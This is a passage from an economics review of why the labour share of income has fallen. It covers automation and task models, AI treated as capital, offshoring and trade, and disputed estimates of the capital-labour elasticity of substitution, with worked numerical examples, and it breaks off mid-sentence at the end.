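But Martinez also finds an exception. The labour share rises if the least automated firms become more automated. To see why, imagine ten workers who each run one machine. Five run modern machines that produce 4 units each, and the other five run old machines that produce 2. There are spare old machines, so competition for workers pushes the wage up to 2. Output is 30, total wages are 20 and the labour share is 67 per cent. If the modern machines improve and produce 5 units each, output rises to 35 while total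 wages stay at 20, so the labour share falls to 57 per cent. If the old machines improve instead and produce 3 units each, output is also 35, but the wage rises to 3 and the labour share rises to 86 per cent.

This exception comes from the way technology spreads. In the simplest task model, firms can rent any number of the new machines, so nobody earns extra income from owning a scarce modern one. In Martinez's model, each firm has exclusive use of its technology. When the worst machines improve, firms with better machines have to pay more for labour, and their owners earn less from their advantage. So the claim that automation always lowers the labour share depends on an assumption about who can use the new technology, but not on one about σ.

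Having many industries creates a different problem, and Restrepo's formula for the aggregate labour share shows why the total effect is then harder to sign. With one kind of worker and a fixed number of them, the formula simplifies to:

% change in labour share ≈ −d + (1 − σ′) × % change in wage + reallocation

Here d is the average percentage of labour's tasks that industries automate. σ′ measures how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy, and plays the same role as σ in Grossman and Oberfield's equation. Higher wages alone can't offset the loss of tasks, for the same reason as with one industry. The sign is uncertain because the reallocation term, which captures the movement of spending between industries with high and low labour shares, can be positive or negative.

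Suppose an economy spends half its income on manufactured goods and half on services. Labour receives 40 per cent of income in manufacturing and 80 per cent in services, or 60 per cent overall. Buyers want goods and services in fixed proportions, and λ is one within each industry. Manufacturers then automate a twentieth of the tasks that their workers do, which lowers the labour share in manufacturing to 38 per cent. The aggregate labour share depends on how much cheaper the machines are:

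| Cost of the newly automated tasks, relative to labour | Spending on services | Aggregate labour share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| One tenth | 51.6% | 59.7% |
| One hundredth | 53.1% | 60.3% |

Manufactured goods get cheaper and services get more expensive as wages rise. Since buyers still want both in the same proportions, they spend more of their income on services, where labour's share is higher. In the bottom row, this shift is large enough to raise the aggregate labour share even though automation lowered labour's share in manufacturing.

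This result requires an extreme cost saving, even if buyers never substitute goods for services. Reallocation can also lower the labour share, for example if automation makes a capital-intensive industry's products cheaper and buyers respond by spending more on them. Reallocation between firms in the same industry probably matters little because, as Restrepo notes, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2020) found that plants within an industry have similar ratios of capital to labour.

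A study of French firms shows how cheaper capital's effect on firms' relative sizes can differ from its total effect on the labour share. As Grossman and Oberfield describe it, Lashkari and colleagues (2021) found that large firms use more computer hardware and software per unit of output than small ones. In their model, computers and labour are gross complements, so cheaper computers raise the labour share inside every firm, but they also help large firms, which have lower labour shares, to grow at the expense of small ones. Their σ for the whole economy was no higher than one, so Lashkari and colleagues concluded that cheaper computers had not lowered the French labour share overall, which is what the condition for cheaper capital predicts.

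### Models that represent AI as a stock of capital

The condition on σ returns in models that add artificial intelligence as another type of capital, without letting it change which tasks machines do. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, studies how AI and longer lives affect wages, saving and the number of children people have. Firms in the model use labour L, physical capital K and AI capital A, and their output is:

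Y = K^α · [L^ρ + (φA)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here φ is the productivity of AI, α is the share of physical capital, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI capital. An increase in A is capital accumulation, and an increase in φ makes existing AI capital more productive. Because the weights on labour and AI are fixed, neither change moves a task from a worker to a machine in the sense of the task model.

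Yango proves that more AI capital lowers the labour share if and only if σ is above one. If AI capital receives a fraction a of the income that goes to labour and AI together, one per cent more AI capital changes the labour share by −ρ · a per cent. In the baseline version σ is 2, so ρ is 0.5, and a is 0.206. Ten per cent more AI capital, with the amounts of labour and physical capital unchanged, then has these effects:

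| | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Output | +1.38% |
| Wage | +0.35% |
| Labour share | −1.03% |
| Rental rate of AI capital | −4.65% |

The labour share starts at 53 per cent and falls by about half a percentage point. The wage rises because it depends on a different threshold. In this model, more AI capital raises the wage if σ is below 1/α, or about 3.03. For any σ between 1 and 3.03, AI raises wages and lowers the labour share. Yango calls this "complementarity", meaning that AI makes an extra hour of labour more valuable, although labour and AI are gross substitutes throughout this range.

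Yango also splits the wage change into a productivity effect and a displacement effect, borrowing the terms from task models. But Yango's displacement effect is ρ · a, which becomes a gain for workers when σ is below one. With a σ of 0.5 and the same starting value of a, ten per cent more AI capital would raise the labour share by about 2 per cent. In the task model, losing tasks to machines hurts labour at any σ.

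The choice of a σ of 2 therefore matters a great deal. Yango calls it deliberately conservative because it is higher than most estimates, which makes it harder for AI to raise wages in the model. But a high σ also makes it easier for the model to predict a fall in the labour share. Yango describes a σ above one as empirically well supported, yet most of the estimates the paper cites are below one, and at those values the model predicts that AI raises the labour share. These estimates are for capital in general. AI may well replace labour more easily than buildings or lorries do, but that needs separate evidence, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates are scarce.

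The threshold also depends on how a model combines the different kinds of capital. Yango's baseline holds physical capital's share of income constant. In a more general version that share varies, and the threshold for the labour share can differ from one. If the elasticity between physical capital and the combination of labour and AI is 0.5, and physical capital receives a third of income, the formula implies that AI capital lowers the labour share when σ is above 0.75. The threshold is below one in this case because more AI makes physical capital relatively scarce, which raises physical capital's share of income.

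The way a model groups its inputs can determine in advance whether capital and labour are gross substitutes. Joachim Hubmer (2020) used a production function that first combines equipment with buildings and then combines the result with labour, and concluded that falling equipment prices had lowered the US labour share. Grossman and Oberfield point out that this structure forces capital and labour to be gross substitutes in the whole economy. If a model combines equipment with labour first, as Yango does with AI, capital as a whole and labour can still be gross complements.

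In their paper on the "automation paradox", Autor and Kausik argue that a lower labour share has raised wages. They explicitly assume that changes in the share come from new processes or products, or from capital accumulation with σ above one. If the share fell because firms gained market power, they would expect wages to fall too.

Their own estimates of σ are 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other eleven countries together. The US estimate is clearly below one, but the estimate for the other countries is too imprecise to rule out a value above one. Both estimates depend on the unit used to measure capital. Taken at face value, the US estimate means that capital accumulation alone would have raised the labour share. Innovation would then have to account for the whole fall in the US share and also offset the rise from capital accumulation.

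## How moving tasks abroad changes the labour share

A firm can also move a task from domestic workers to workers in another country, either at its own foreign subsidiary or at an outside supplier. This is called offshoring. Domestic workers lose the task, as they do when a machine takes it over. But the new payment for the task goes abroad, so it is no longer part of domestic income, instead of adding to the income of domestic capital.

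### Foreign workers in place of machines

The standard theory comes from Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*, which appeared in its final form in 2008. Their model arranges the tasks of low-skilled workers in order, from the easiest to the hardest to do at a distance. Task i takes β · t(i) times as much labour abroad as at home, where t rises along the line and β falls when communication or transport improves. Firms offshore tasks up to a point I, where the lower foreign wage W* only just makes up for the extra labour:

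W = β · t(I) · W*

If foreign workers earn 40 per cent of the home wage and a task takes 1.5 times as much labour abroad, offshoring cuts the cost of the task by 40 per cent. A task at the boundary costs the same in both places, so offshoring it saves nothing, just as automating a task saves nothing if a machine does it at the same cost as a worker.

When β falls, firms pay less for the tasks they had already moved abroad. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this the productivity effect, because it raises demand for the remaining domestic workers as if they had become more productive. But the workers whose tasks have just moved need other jobs. If half of all low-skill tasks are abroad, the home economy behaves as if it had twice as many low-skilled workers. In a large country, offshoring can also lower the world price of goods that use a lot of low-skilled labour, and so reduce low-skilled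 wages.

In a small economy that makes two goods from two kinds of labour and can't influence world prices, only the productivity effect remains, so the workers whose tasks move abroad earn higher wages. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg use this case as a teaching device, not a description of any real country. If the economy makes a single good, moving the first tasks abroad lowers these workers' wages, because firms don't yet have any tasks abroad to save money on. Later improvements in offshoring can raise those wages.

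Unlike offshoring, immigration in this model gives firms no saving that could raise demand for domestic workers. Employers pay immigrants the same wage as everyone else, so the gain from lower moving costs goes to the immigrants.

### The effect on domestic income

Suppose a product sells for 100, of which 65 goes to labour and 35 to capital. The firm then buys tasks that used to cost 20 in domestic wages from a foreign supplier for 12. Competition brings the price down to 92. Domestic value added is 92 minus the 12 paid abroad, or 80, and labour receives 45 of it. The table compares this with two other cases:

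| | Price | Domestic value added | Labour income | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 100 | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| Foreign workers do the tasks for 12 | 92 | 80 | 45 | 56% |
| Same, but the firm keeps its price at 100 | 100 | 88 | 45 | 51% |
| Machines do the tasks for 12 | 92 | 92 | 45 | 49% |

Automation lowers the labour share more than offshoring does, because the 12 paid for machines stays in domestic income as capital income. Offshoring has the same effect on the domestic accounts as automation with a free machine. The size of the saving doesn't affect the labour share as long as the firm passes it on through a lower price. If the foreign supplier charged 4, the price would fall to 84, and domestic value added would still be 80.

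Offshoring lowers the labour share only if the tasks that move use more labour, relative to capital, than those that stay. In the example, the offshored tasks use only labour. If they had used 13 of labour and 7 of capital, the same mix as the whole product, labour would receive 52 of the remaining 80, and its share would still be 65 per cent.

The size of the fall also depends on whether the labour share is measured against GDP or national income. If the foreign supplier is the firm's own subsidiary and earns a profit of 2 on its sales of 12, that profit counts towards the home country's national income but not its GDP. Labour's share of national income is then 45 out of 82, or 55 per cent. Reshef and Santoni find that in countries with large net direct investments abroad, the labour share of national income has fallen by more than the labour share of GDP.

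### What adjusts next

The firm sells more when its price falls, but after an 8 per cent fall it would have to sell 44 per cent more to need as much domestic labour as before. Even then the labour share would stay at 56 per cent, because the firm would also need 44 per cent more capital.

For the labour share to change again, wages or the rental rate of capital have to change. Suppose every firm in the economy offshores the same tasks, and the displaced workers find jobs doing the tasks that remain. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's equations, with capital in the place of high-skilled workers, then give the following rule for a small fall in the cost of offshoring when the amounts of capital and domestic labour are fixed:

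% change in (labour income ÷ capital income) = productivity effect − (1/σ) × % increase in effective labour supply

Here σ measures how easily capital can replace workers' tasks, wherever people do them. The effective labour supply is the number of domestic workers divided by 1 − I, so it grows as tasks leave. A low σ makes the labour share fall by more, because the economy then finds it hard to absorb the displaced workers without more capital. The table applies the same model to the example, with wages measured in units of the product:

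| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour share, capital stock fixed | 49% | 59% | 63% |
| Change in the wage, capital stock fixed | −18% | +0.3% | +6% |
| Labour share, rental rate fixed | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Change in the wage, rental rate fixed | +18% | +18% | +18% |

If firms can get any amount of capital at a fixed rental rate, σ makes no difference. The wage rises until domestic workers earn 53 per unit of output. Adding the 12 paid abroad gives 65, which is what these tasks cost at the start, so firms have no reason to change how much capital they use per task. Domestic value added is 88, and labour's share of it is 60 per cent.

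Offshoring, like automation, can lower the labour share even if capital and labour are not gross substitutes. Elsby and colleagues (2013) argued instead that offshoring leaves more capital-intensive production at home, which lowers the labour share if σ is above one. That condition applies to capital deepening and does not account for the direct loss of tasks. In the example with a fixed capital stock, the labour share would rise only if σ were above about 2.4.

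### Imports and the labour share across industries

Grossman and Oberfield note that surprisingly little research covers trade and the labour share, while the literature on trade and wage inequality is large. The largest estimate of trade's effect on the US labour share comes from the same study by Elsby and colleagues, who compared 59 industries. Their measure of import exposure is the percentage by which an industry's value added would have to grow if the country made all its imports at home. Each extra percentage point of exposure between 1993 and 2010 went with a fall of 0.87 points in employees' share of the industry's value added between 1987 and 2011. Applied to the whole economy, this estimate implies that rising imports could account for 3.3 points of the 3.9-point fall in employees' share.

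Elsby and colleagues did not present this as a causal effect, and there are good reasons not to read it as one. Grossman and Oberfield point out that the measure does not account for where imports come from or how much labour went into them. Imports may also have grown fastest in industries that already had other problems, such as high wages. Shorter-term changes in imports and the labour share also fit a causal reading poorly. US imports grew by more than two per cent of GDP between 1998 and 2000, while the labour share was rising, and imports collapsed in 2009, when the labour share fell sharply.

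*Understanding the decline in the U.S. labor share* (vom Lehn, 2018) deals with part of this problem by using China's exports to other high-income countries in the same industry, which should reflect what China had become able to sell rather than conditions in American factories. By this measure, import competition still played a significant part in the overall decline, mostly by replacing occupations made up of routine tasks, but it could not explain why the labour share fell faster after 2000. The exports would still partly reflect automation if the same industries were automating in all rich countries and this changed what those countries bought from China.

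Autor and colleagues (2020) looked at manufacturing alone and, according to Grossman and Oberfield, found no evidence that the labour share fell more in industries with larger increases in Chinese imports. The other results may differ because much of the correlation comes from comparing manufacturing with services. Manufacturing had both more imports and more robots, so that comparison can't show which mattered.

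Import competition differs from offshoring. If Chinese rivals drive half the firms in an industry out of business and the other half carry on as before, employment falls but the industry's labour share doesn't. A better test would measure the tasks that firms move abroad.

Abdih and Danninger (2017), in *What Explains the Decline of the U.S. Labor Share of Income?*, tested whether offshoring lowered the labour share, using data on 17 industries in each US state from 2001 to 2014. They rated occupations by how easily someone could do the work from another country, then averaged the ratings over the workers in each industry. If offshoring lowered the labour share, it should have fallen more in industries with more offshorable jobs. The estimated effect was slightly positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

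The problem may be how offshorability is measured. The measure rates a job as hard to offshore if it involves meeting people or being on site, and it counts handling objects and controlling machines as on-site work. As a result, assembly-line work is rated hard to offshore, although firms have been moving it abroad for decades, and proofreaders and financial analysts rank among the most offshorable occupations. Manufacturing ranks eleventh out of the 17 industries, even though its use of foreign inputs grew the most.

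Abdih and Danninger find that actual trade is associated with a lower labour share, as expected. They attribute 29 per cent of the fall within industries and states to imported inputs, 19 per cent to import competition, 51 per cent to routine tasks that firms could automate, and roughly another fifth to the decline of unions. These contributions total more than 100 per cent because other changes, such as rising education, partly offset the fall.

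These figures are less precise than they look because Abdih and Danninger had no import data for individual states. They multiplied each industry's national figure by the state's share of that industry's output. California's manufacturers therefore get a higher figure than Maine's because they produce more, even if they don't import a larger part of their inputs. As a result, the 599 observations contain little more information about trade than the figures for the 17 national industries.

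### The price of imported materials

Trade can also lower the labour share without moving any tasks. Castro-Vincenzi and Kleinman (2026), in *Intermediate Input Prices and the Labor Share*, argue that expensive materials lower the labour share if firms earn profits and cannot easily use less material per unit of labour and capital.

Suppose a firm spends 30 on labour, 20 on capital and 50 on materials, and adds a markup of 10 per cent to its total costs. It sells its output for 110, so value added is 60 and the labour share is 50 per cent. If its spending on materials then rises to 70, its costs are 120 and it sells its output for 132. Profit rises from 10 to 12 because the firm earns the same markup on a larger materials bill. Value added is now 62, and the labour share has dropped to 48.4 per cent.

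In a 2020 version of their paper, Castro-Vincenzi and Kleinman estimated that an industry with an average change in the price of its imported materials lost 6.2 points of labour share relative to one with no change. They linked this to China, whose growth may have raised the world price of raw materials in the early 2000s. In the 2026 version, they add causal evidence from local labour markets and use the mechanism to explain why labour shares have changed differently across countries.

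Firms offshore more when foreign inputs get cheaper, whereas materials lower the labour share when they get more expensive. An industry's spending on imported inputs can rise for either reason, so measuring that spending alone can't separate the two effects.

### Countries that receive the tasks

Karabarbounis and Neiman found that labour shares had also fallen in China, India and Mexico, and by more than in the United States. This is hard to reconcile with a simple trade explanation, in which countries with plenty of labour specialise in labour-intensive goods and their labour shares rise. Offshoring could still be consistent with these declines if the tasks that move are labour-intensive by American standards but capital-intensive by Chinese ones.

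Multinational firms may also help explain the falling labour share. According to Grossman and Oberfield, Sun (2020) found that large firms use more capital-intensive methods and that multinationals take these methods abroad, where they displace smaller local firms. In Sun's model, lower barriers to foreign operations reduced the average country's labour share by 1.2 percentage points. Unlike the industry comparisons, this estimate includes the response of wages, but it depends on the rest of the model being right.

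Leblebicioğlu and Weinberger (2021), also described by Grossman and Oberfield, studied Indian manufacturers during the trade reforms of the 1990s. There, by contrast, lower tariffs on capital goods and greater openness to foreign investment went with a higher ratio of labour income to capital income. Cheaper capital would have this effect if σ were below one. Tariffs on competing products and on intermediate inputs had no clear relationship with the ratio.

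### Separating offshoring from automation

The tasks that are easiest to automate are often also easy to offshore. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg cite Levy and Murnane's (2004) argument that routine work moves abroad more easily because clear rules leave less room for misunderstanding. Clear rules also make a task easier to program. So when researchers find that labour shares fell most in industries with many routine jobs, they may be measuring the effects of both automation and offshoring. Vom Lehn's finding that imports replaced routine occupations suggests that trade caused some of the 51 per cent Abdih and Danninger attribute to automation.

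Automation and offshoring can also have a common cause. Better computers and communications let firms both automate office work and manage factories on another continent. Grossman and Oberfield warn that studies of immediate causes like these can count the same underlying change twice.

Trade statistics are only a rough guide to which tasks have moved abroad, because they record the full value of goods crossing a border, not the value each country added. If the foreign supplier in the example uses 3 worth of American components, only 9 of the 12 is foreign work. The statistics also omit many business services. The usual figures for imported inputs are based on the assumption that imports make up the same share of a product's use as an input as of its total supply. On that basis, Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg calculate that the imported share of inputs used by US goods producers rose from 7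 per cent in 1972 to 18 per cent in 2000, but the figure doesn't show which tasks moved.

Even with better data on tasks, comparisons between industries would not give the effect on the whole economy, because they leave out economy-wide changes in wages and the rental rate. In the example, at given wages and rental rates, a firm that offshores has a labour share about nine points lower than a firm that doesn't. If every firm offshores, the economy's labour share falls by about five points when the rental rate is fixed, but by about sixteen when the capital stock is fixed and σ is 0.5. Elsby and colleagues' 3.3 points could therefore be too high or too low even if imports caused the whole difference between industries.

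## Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour

Economists have been estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, since the early 1960s, and they still disagree about whether it is above or below one. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies. Three quarters lie between zero and one, and about a fifth are above one. Gechert and colleagues point out that a modeller could find support for almost any value up to 1.5.

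The answer matters most for the theory that cheaper capital has lowered the labour share, which fails if σ is below one.

### Why σ is hard to estimate

Ideally, a researcher would lower the rental rate of capital for some firms, change nothing else, and measure how much more capital they used per worker. Such experiments are rarely possible in real economies, because the price and quantity of capital affect each other. Suppose machines become more useful, so firms want more of them. If savers supply more capital only at a higher return, the rental rate rises along with the capital stock. Firms then use more capital as it gets more expensive, and a researcher who mistook this for a response to the price would conclude that σ is negative.

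Technical change causes another problem. When technology makes workers or machines more productive, firms' choices follow this rule, which is a standard equation in the literature:

% change in (capital ÷ labour) = σ × % change in (wage ÷ rental rate) + (1 − σ) × % change in (labour efficiency ÷ capital efficiency)

Labour efficiency is how much work an hour of labour provides, and capital efficiency is the equivalent for machines. Nobody observes either, so estimates of σ depend on assumptions about how they change. For example, if capital per worker grows by 2 per cent a year and the wage grows by 1.5 per cent a year relative to the rental rate, capital's share of income rises. If neither efficiency changes, σ must be 1.33. But if labour efficiency grows 3 per cent a year faster than capital efficiency, the same data imply a σ of 0.67. Automation can also distort these estimates, because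 capital per worker and the capital share can both rise when machines take over tasks, whatever the value of σ.

The rental rate is also hard to measure. Researchers usually construct it from the price of investment goods, the interest rate and depreciation, and many use wages instead. A firm hires until the output of one more hour is worth the wage, so output per worker should rise by σ per cent when the wage rises by one per cent. The same reasoning applies to output per unit of capital and the rental rate. In theory both approaches give the same σ, but in the studies Gechert and colleagues collected, estimates based on the rental rate average 0.4 and those based on the wage average about twice that.

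### What each method holds constant

Time-series studies follow one country over several decades. The country's institutions change slowly, but its technology doesn't stay the same, so researchers have to assume something about how it developed. They often assume that labour and capital efficiency each grow at a constant rate. Pol Antràs (2004) used US time series and found a σ of one or less, according to Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor’s Share?*

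The results of this method vary a good deal, even for the United States. *OECD labour share trends* (Del Río and Rebelo, 2025) lists estimates including 0.50 to 0.60 (Klump and colleagues, 2007) and 0.82 to 0.86 (Jiang and León-Ledesma, 2018). A few estimates for other countries are above one, such as 1.32 for South Africa.

Cross-country studies relate each country's long-run trend in the labour share to its long-run trend in the price of capital. Changes that affected all countries equally, including worldwide advances in technology, do not affect the comparison. The method gives misleading estimates if national technology or policy changed most in the countries where the price of capital fell most.

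A third method compares individual plants that face different wages in the same period. These plants have access to roughly the same inventions, so the general state of technology is constant. The comparison shows how a single plant responds, and the researcher must then work out what that implies for the whole economy. Glover and Short consider this method the most precise, but many countries lack the detailed data it needs.

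### The estimates above one

The best-known estimate of σ above one comes from Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*. They compared trends across countries, using the price of investment goods relative to consumption goods in place of the rental rate. Labour shares fell more where investment goods had become cheaper. Their preferred estimate is 1.25, which implies that the worldwide fall of about 25 per cent in the relative price of investment goods explains roughly half of the global decline in the labour share.

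Suppose capital receives 40 per cent of income in two countries, and investment goods become 10 per cent cheaper in one but keep their price in the other. If σ is 1.25, capital's share in the first country rises by about 2.5 per cent, to 41 per cent of income, so the labour share falls by one percentage point more than in the second. If σ is one, the change in the labour share is the same in both countries.

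Grossman and Oberfield doubt that the relationship between cheaper capital and the falling labour share is causal. Many countries import most of their machinery, so opening up to trade makes capital cheaper, but it also changes demand for labour in other ways. Investment goods also became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, though more slowly, while the labour share was stable.

Automation could distort the estimate in the same way as trade. Suppose σ is really 0.8. Investment goods become 20 per cent cheaper in one country, and because the new machines are also more capable, firms there give machines 10 per cent more tasks. Nothing changes in the other country. In the simplest task model, the lower price reduces the capital share by 4.4 per cent and automation raises it by 10 per cent. A researcher who compared only prices and capital shares in the two countries would calculate a σ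 of 1.23. An estimate above one could therefore reflect automation rather than easy substitution.

Hubmer's evidence that capital and labour are gross substitutes comes from comparing industries. According to Grossman and Oberfield, Hubmer separated equipment, which has become much cheaper, from buildings, whose price has been fairly stable. Labour shares fell more in industries that used a lot of equipment relative to buildings.

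Like other comparisons between industries, this one does not capture the effect of a general rise in wages, which depends on the economy-wide σ. Hubmer's production function restricts that σ to values above one. Grossman and Oberfield add that equipment may replace unskilled workers while making skilled workers more useful, which would make the industry comparison even harder to interpret.

### What happens to the cross-country result

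Glover and Short re-examined Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate using the same data. Their main criticism is that the price of investment goods is a poor measure of the rental rate while an economy is adjusting. When investment goods get cheaper, building up more capital takes years. Consumption grows unusually fast in the meantime, and in the standard growth model this goes with a high real interest rate. The rental rate therefore falls later than the price.

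If the price of investment goods fell sharply in the 1970s and then levelled off, and σ were slightly above one, the rental rate would still be falling in the 1980s and the labour share would fall slightly with it. A researcher whose data began in 1980 would see the labour share decline while the price hardly moved, and conclude that the labour share is very sensitive to the price of capital. Glover and Short simulated such an economy with a σ of 1.01 and found that ignoring this gradual adjustment produced estimates of σ well above the true value.

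They then changed the original method in several ways. Each figure is an average over four combinations of data sources:

| Method | Average σ |
| --- | --- |
| Original method, countries with at least 15 years of data | 1.26 |
| Same, with a rental rate that allows for consumption growth | 1.11 |
| Same, with an estimator that doesn't give less weight to unusual countries | 1.07 |
| Original method, countries with at least 10 years of data | 1.01 |
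| Original method, countries with at least 20 years of data | 0.95 |

The better rental rate removes more than half of the gap between the original estimate and one. But in the fourth row, the gap disappears even with the original rental rate, once more countries are added to the sample. According to Glover and Short's formula, leaving out the adjustment normally pushes estimates further from one, and it can't turn a σ below one into a σ above one. So the choice of countries may matter more than the theoretical point they emphasise. With one of the data sources, the original estimator gave three countries no weight.

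Glover and Short, whose paper was published in 2020, find an average σ of 0.973 using their preferred method and data from 77 to 86 countries. The average is 0.948 when they use real interest rates instead of consumption growth. Even with a σ of 1.027, which they treat as an upper bound, cheaper investment goods would explain only about 6 per cent of the global fall in the labour share. Grossman and Oberfield summarise the paper as finding no correlation between trends in investment prices and in labour shares once the researcher either changes the sample or allows for interest rates.

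A 2017 International Monetary Fund study found that cheaper investment goods lowered labour shares in developed countries but not in emerging ones. Glover and Short also re-estimated this effect using their rental rate, and found that in developed countries it was half as large and no longer statistically significant.

These results are good evidence against a σ of 1.25, but weaker evidence that σ is close to one. In this kind of regression, the estimate of σ is one whenever the labour share and the rental rate are unrelated in the data, and errors in the data can hide a real relationship. Glover and Short use investment prices to remove some of the error in their rental rate, but this doesn't help if the investment prices are wrong. They get similar results for rich and poor countries, so they argue that the problem is small. If the errors are large, σ could be further from one than they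 estimate.

### Why the economy's σ can exceed a factory's

Most other work puts σ below one. Robert Chirinko surveyed the literature in 2008, and Glover and Short note that most estimates in that survey and a later one were below one. Grossman and Oberfield cite Lawrence's *Recent Declines in Labor's Share in US Income* (2015) as another study with this result.

Oberfield and Raval (2021) give the most careful estimate from plant data in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, putting σ for US manufacturing as a whole between 0.5 and 0.7. They used the 1987 to 2007 editions of the Census of Manufactures to estimate how plants respond to prices, then calculated σ for the whole sector from those responses.

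The calculation is necessary because firms aren't the only ones who respond to prices. When wages rise, each plant may use more capital per worker. Products that take a lot of labour to make also become more expensive, so customers buy less from labour-intensive plants and more from capital-intensive ones. Capital per worker then rises in the sector even if no plant changes how it works. In an earlier version of the paper, Raval and Oberfield (2014) show that the result is a weighted average:

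aggregate σ = (1 − h) × plant-level σ + h × elasticity of demand

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which a plant's sales fall when its price rises by one per cent. The weight h is larger when plants differ more in how much capital they use, and zero if they are all alike.

Suppose a sector has two plants of equal size. Capital accounts for 20 per cent of costs in one and 50 per cent in the other. Within each plant σ is 0.5, and the elasticity of demand is 4. Wages now rise by one per cent:

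| | Rise in capital per worker |
| --- | --- |
| Both plants use more capital per worker | 0.45% |
| Customers move to the capital-intensive plant | 0.40% |
| Total for the sector | 0.85% |

In this example, the sector's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.85, although each plant's is only 0.5. The variable h, which measures how much plants differ in their use of capital, is about 0.1. At that level, the elasticity of demand would have to exceed 5.6 for the sector's σ to be above one. Oberfield and Raval found that actual plants in the same industry use fairly similar amounts of capital, so h is small and the aggregate σ stays well below one.

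Grossman and Oberfield report that in the model from the French study by Lashkari and colleagues, cheaper computers account for about half of the rise in the labour share within firms between 1995 and 2007, and for about half of the fall caused by business moving to large firms.

Another advantage of plant data is that Oberfield and Raval can estimate σ at one point in time, without assuming anything about how technology develops. They can then subtract the response to prices from the actual change in the labour share, and what is left must have another cause, such as technology. In a 2014 working paper, they concluded that changes in the prices of capital and labour alone can't explain the decline. They also found that σ is considerably higher in less developed countries, so the US figure may not apply elsewhere. That figure also covers only manufacturing, while most Americans work in services.

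### Publication bias

An average of published estimates can be wrong even if every study is competent. Suppose the true σ is 0.5 and each study's estimate has a standard error of 0.4. Some estimates will be negative by chance. A negative σ makes little sense, so researchers are likely to look for a mistake and try another specification. They are less likely to do this with an estimate of 1.1, although its error is similar in size. If researchers drop all the negative results, the average of the rest is 0.58. If they publish only results significantly above zero, the average is about 1.0.

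Without this kind of selection, imprecise studies would err in both directions and give the same average as precise ones, but Gechert and colleagues find that imprecise studies report higher values. In their simplest test, the expected estimate is 0.49 plus 0.88 times the standard error, so a perfectly precise study would find a σ of about 0.5. Four more elaborate methods give between 0.43 and 0.55, compared with an uncorrected average of 0.9 when each study counts equally.

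Gechert and colleagues also use all the estimates to calculate what a study with good methods would find, and get 0.3, with a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.6. They acknowledge that "good methods" is partly a matter of taste, but say that two preferences are enough to get this result: comparing industries rather than countries, and using information about the rental rate instead of wages alone.

The second preference may make the estimate of σ too low. Studies of this type often relate output per unit of capital to the rental rate. Errors in the rental rate make that relationship look weaker than it is, which moves the estimate towards zero. Glover and Short's regressions use the labour share instead of output per unit of capital, and there the same errors move the estimate towards one. A true value between 0.3 and 0.97 could therefore have produced both results.

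Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, use 2,419 US estimates from 77 studies to put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. They reject a value of one throughout. Most estimates for single industries don't differ significantly from the aggregate.

The two reviews disagree about why results vary. Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how studies model technical change. Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about technical change make little systematic difference, and that publication bias, the type of data and the use of the rental rate matter more. They cover more than 100 countries, which could explain part of the disagreement. Both reviews also pool studies of single industries with studies of whole countries, which don't measure the same σ. That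 makes the exact averages less reliable than the finding that σ is below one.

### Different kinds of capital

Using a single σ for all capital assumes that warehouses and robots replace labour equally easily. *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* (Eden and Gaggl, 2019) argues that information and communications technology replaces labour to a different degree than other capital. If firms are shifting towards capital that replaces workers more easily, σ for capital as a whole could rise over time.

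Oberfield and Raval find that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) in US manufacturing has declined slightly since the 1970s. Their plant data end in 2007, so their estimates don't reflect the effect of more recent technology.

In *Automation, Human Task Innovation, and Labor Share*, Jeong, Baek and Peri (2024) use manufacturing data from nine European countries and separate robots from other capital. In their model, workers and robots carry out tasks, and firms combine the finished tasks with non-robot capital such as buildings and ordinary machines. They estimate that σ between labour and non-robot capital is below one, but that advances in what robots can do still lower the labour share, as the task model predicts.

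The estimate of σ is the weaker part of this study. It relies on changes in wages and in the prices of robots and other capital, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that these prices may respond to what firms do. Time-series studies have the same problem.

### Falling capital efficiency

Del Río and Rebelo estimate σ for 29 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, making theirs one of the broadest recent sets of estimates. For each country they estimate the production function together with firms' demand for capital and for labour, so a single value of σ has to fit all three. They conclude that σ is probably below one in most of the countries.

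They also split changes in the labour share by cause. On average, capital deepening raised the labour share by about 0.28 per cent a year, as one would expect if σ is below one. Biased technical change lowered it by about 0.33 per cent a year. A third possible cause, a growing gap between what workers produce and what firms pay them, had almost no effect on average, though it was important in France, Germany and Italy.

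Del Río and Rebelo find that labour efficiency rose in most countries, as expected, but capital efficiency fell. The fall seems odd at first because it suggests that machines got worse for decades. They treat it as a real decline and recommend policies to stop it.

The task model offers another interpretation. Del Río and Rebelo's production function has fixed weights on capital and labour, so it cannot represent machines taking over tasks. Suppose the share of tasks done by machines rises from 40 to 44 per cent, and λ and σ are both 0.5. Output and income shares change exactly as they would if capital had become 17 per cent less efficient and labour 15 per cent more efficient. Anyone who fitted a function with fixed weights to this economy would therefore find falling capital efficiency, even though no machine had become less efficient.

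So the pattern in these countries is what automation would produce if σ is below one. But offshoring, for example, could appear in the estimates in the same way, so the pattern doesn't prove that automation is the cause.

### What a σ below one rules out

The difference between the competing estimates is large enough to reverse the effect of cheaper capital. Suppose capital receives 35 per cent of income, there is no pure profit, and the rental rate falls by 25 per cent, about as much as the relative price of investment goods has fallen worldwide. If machines keep doing the same tasks, the new shares are:

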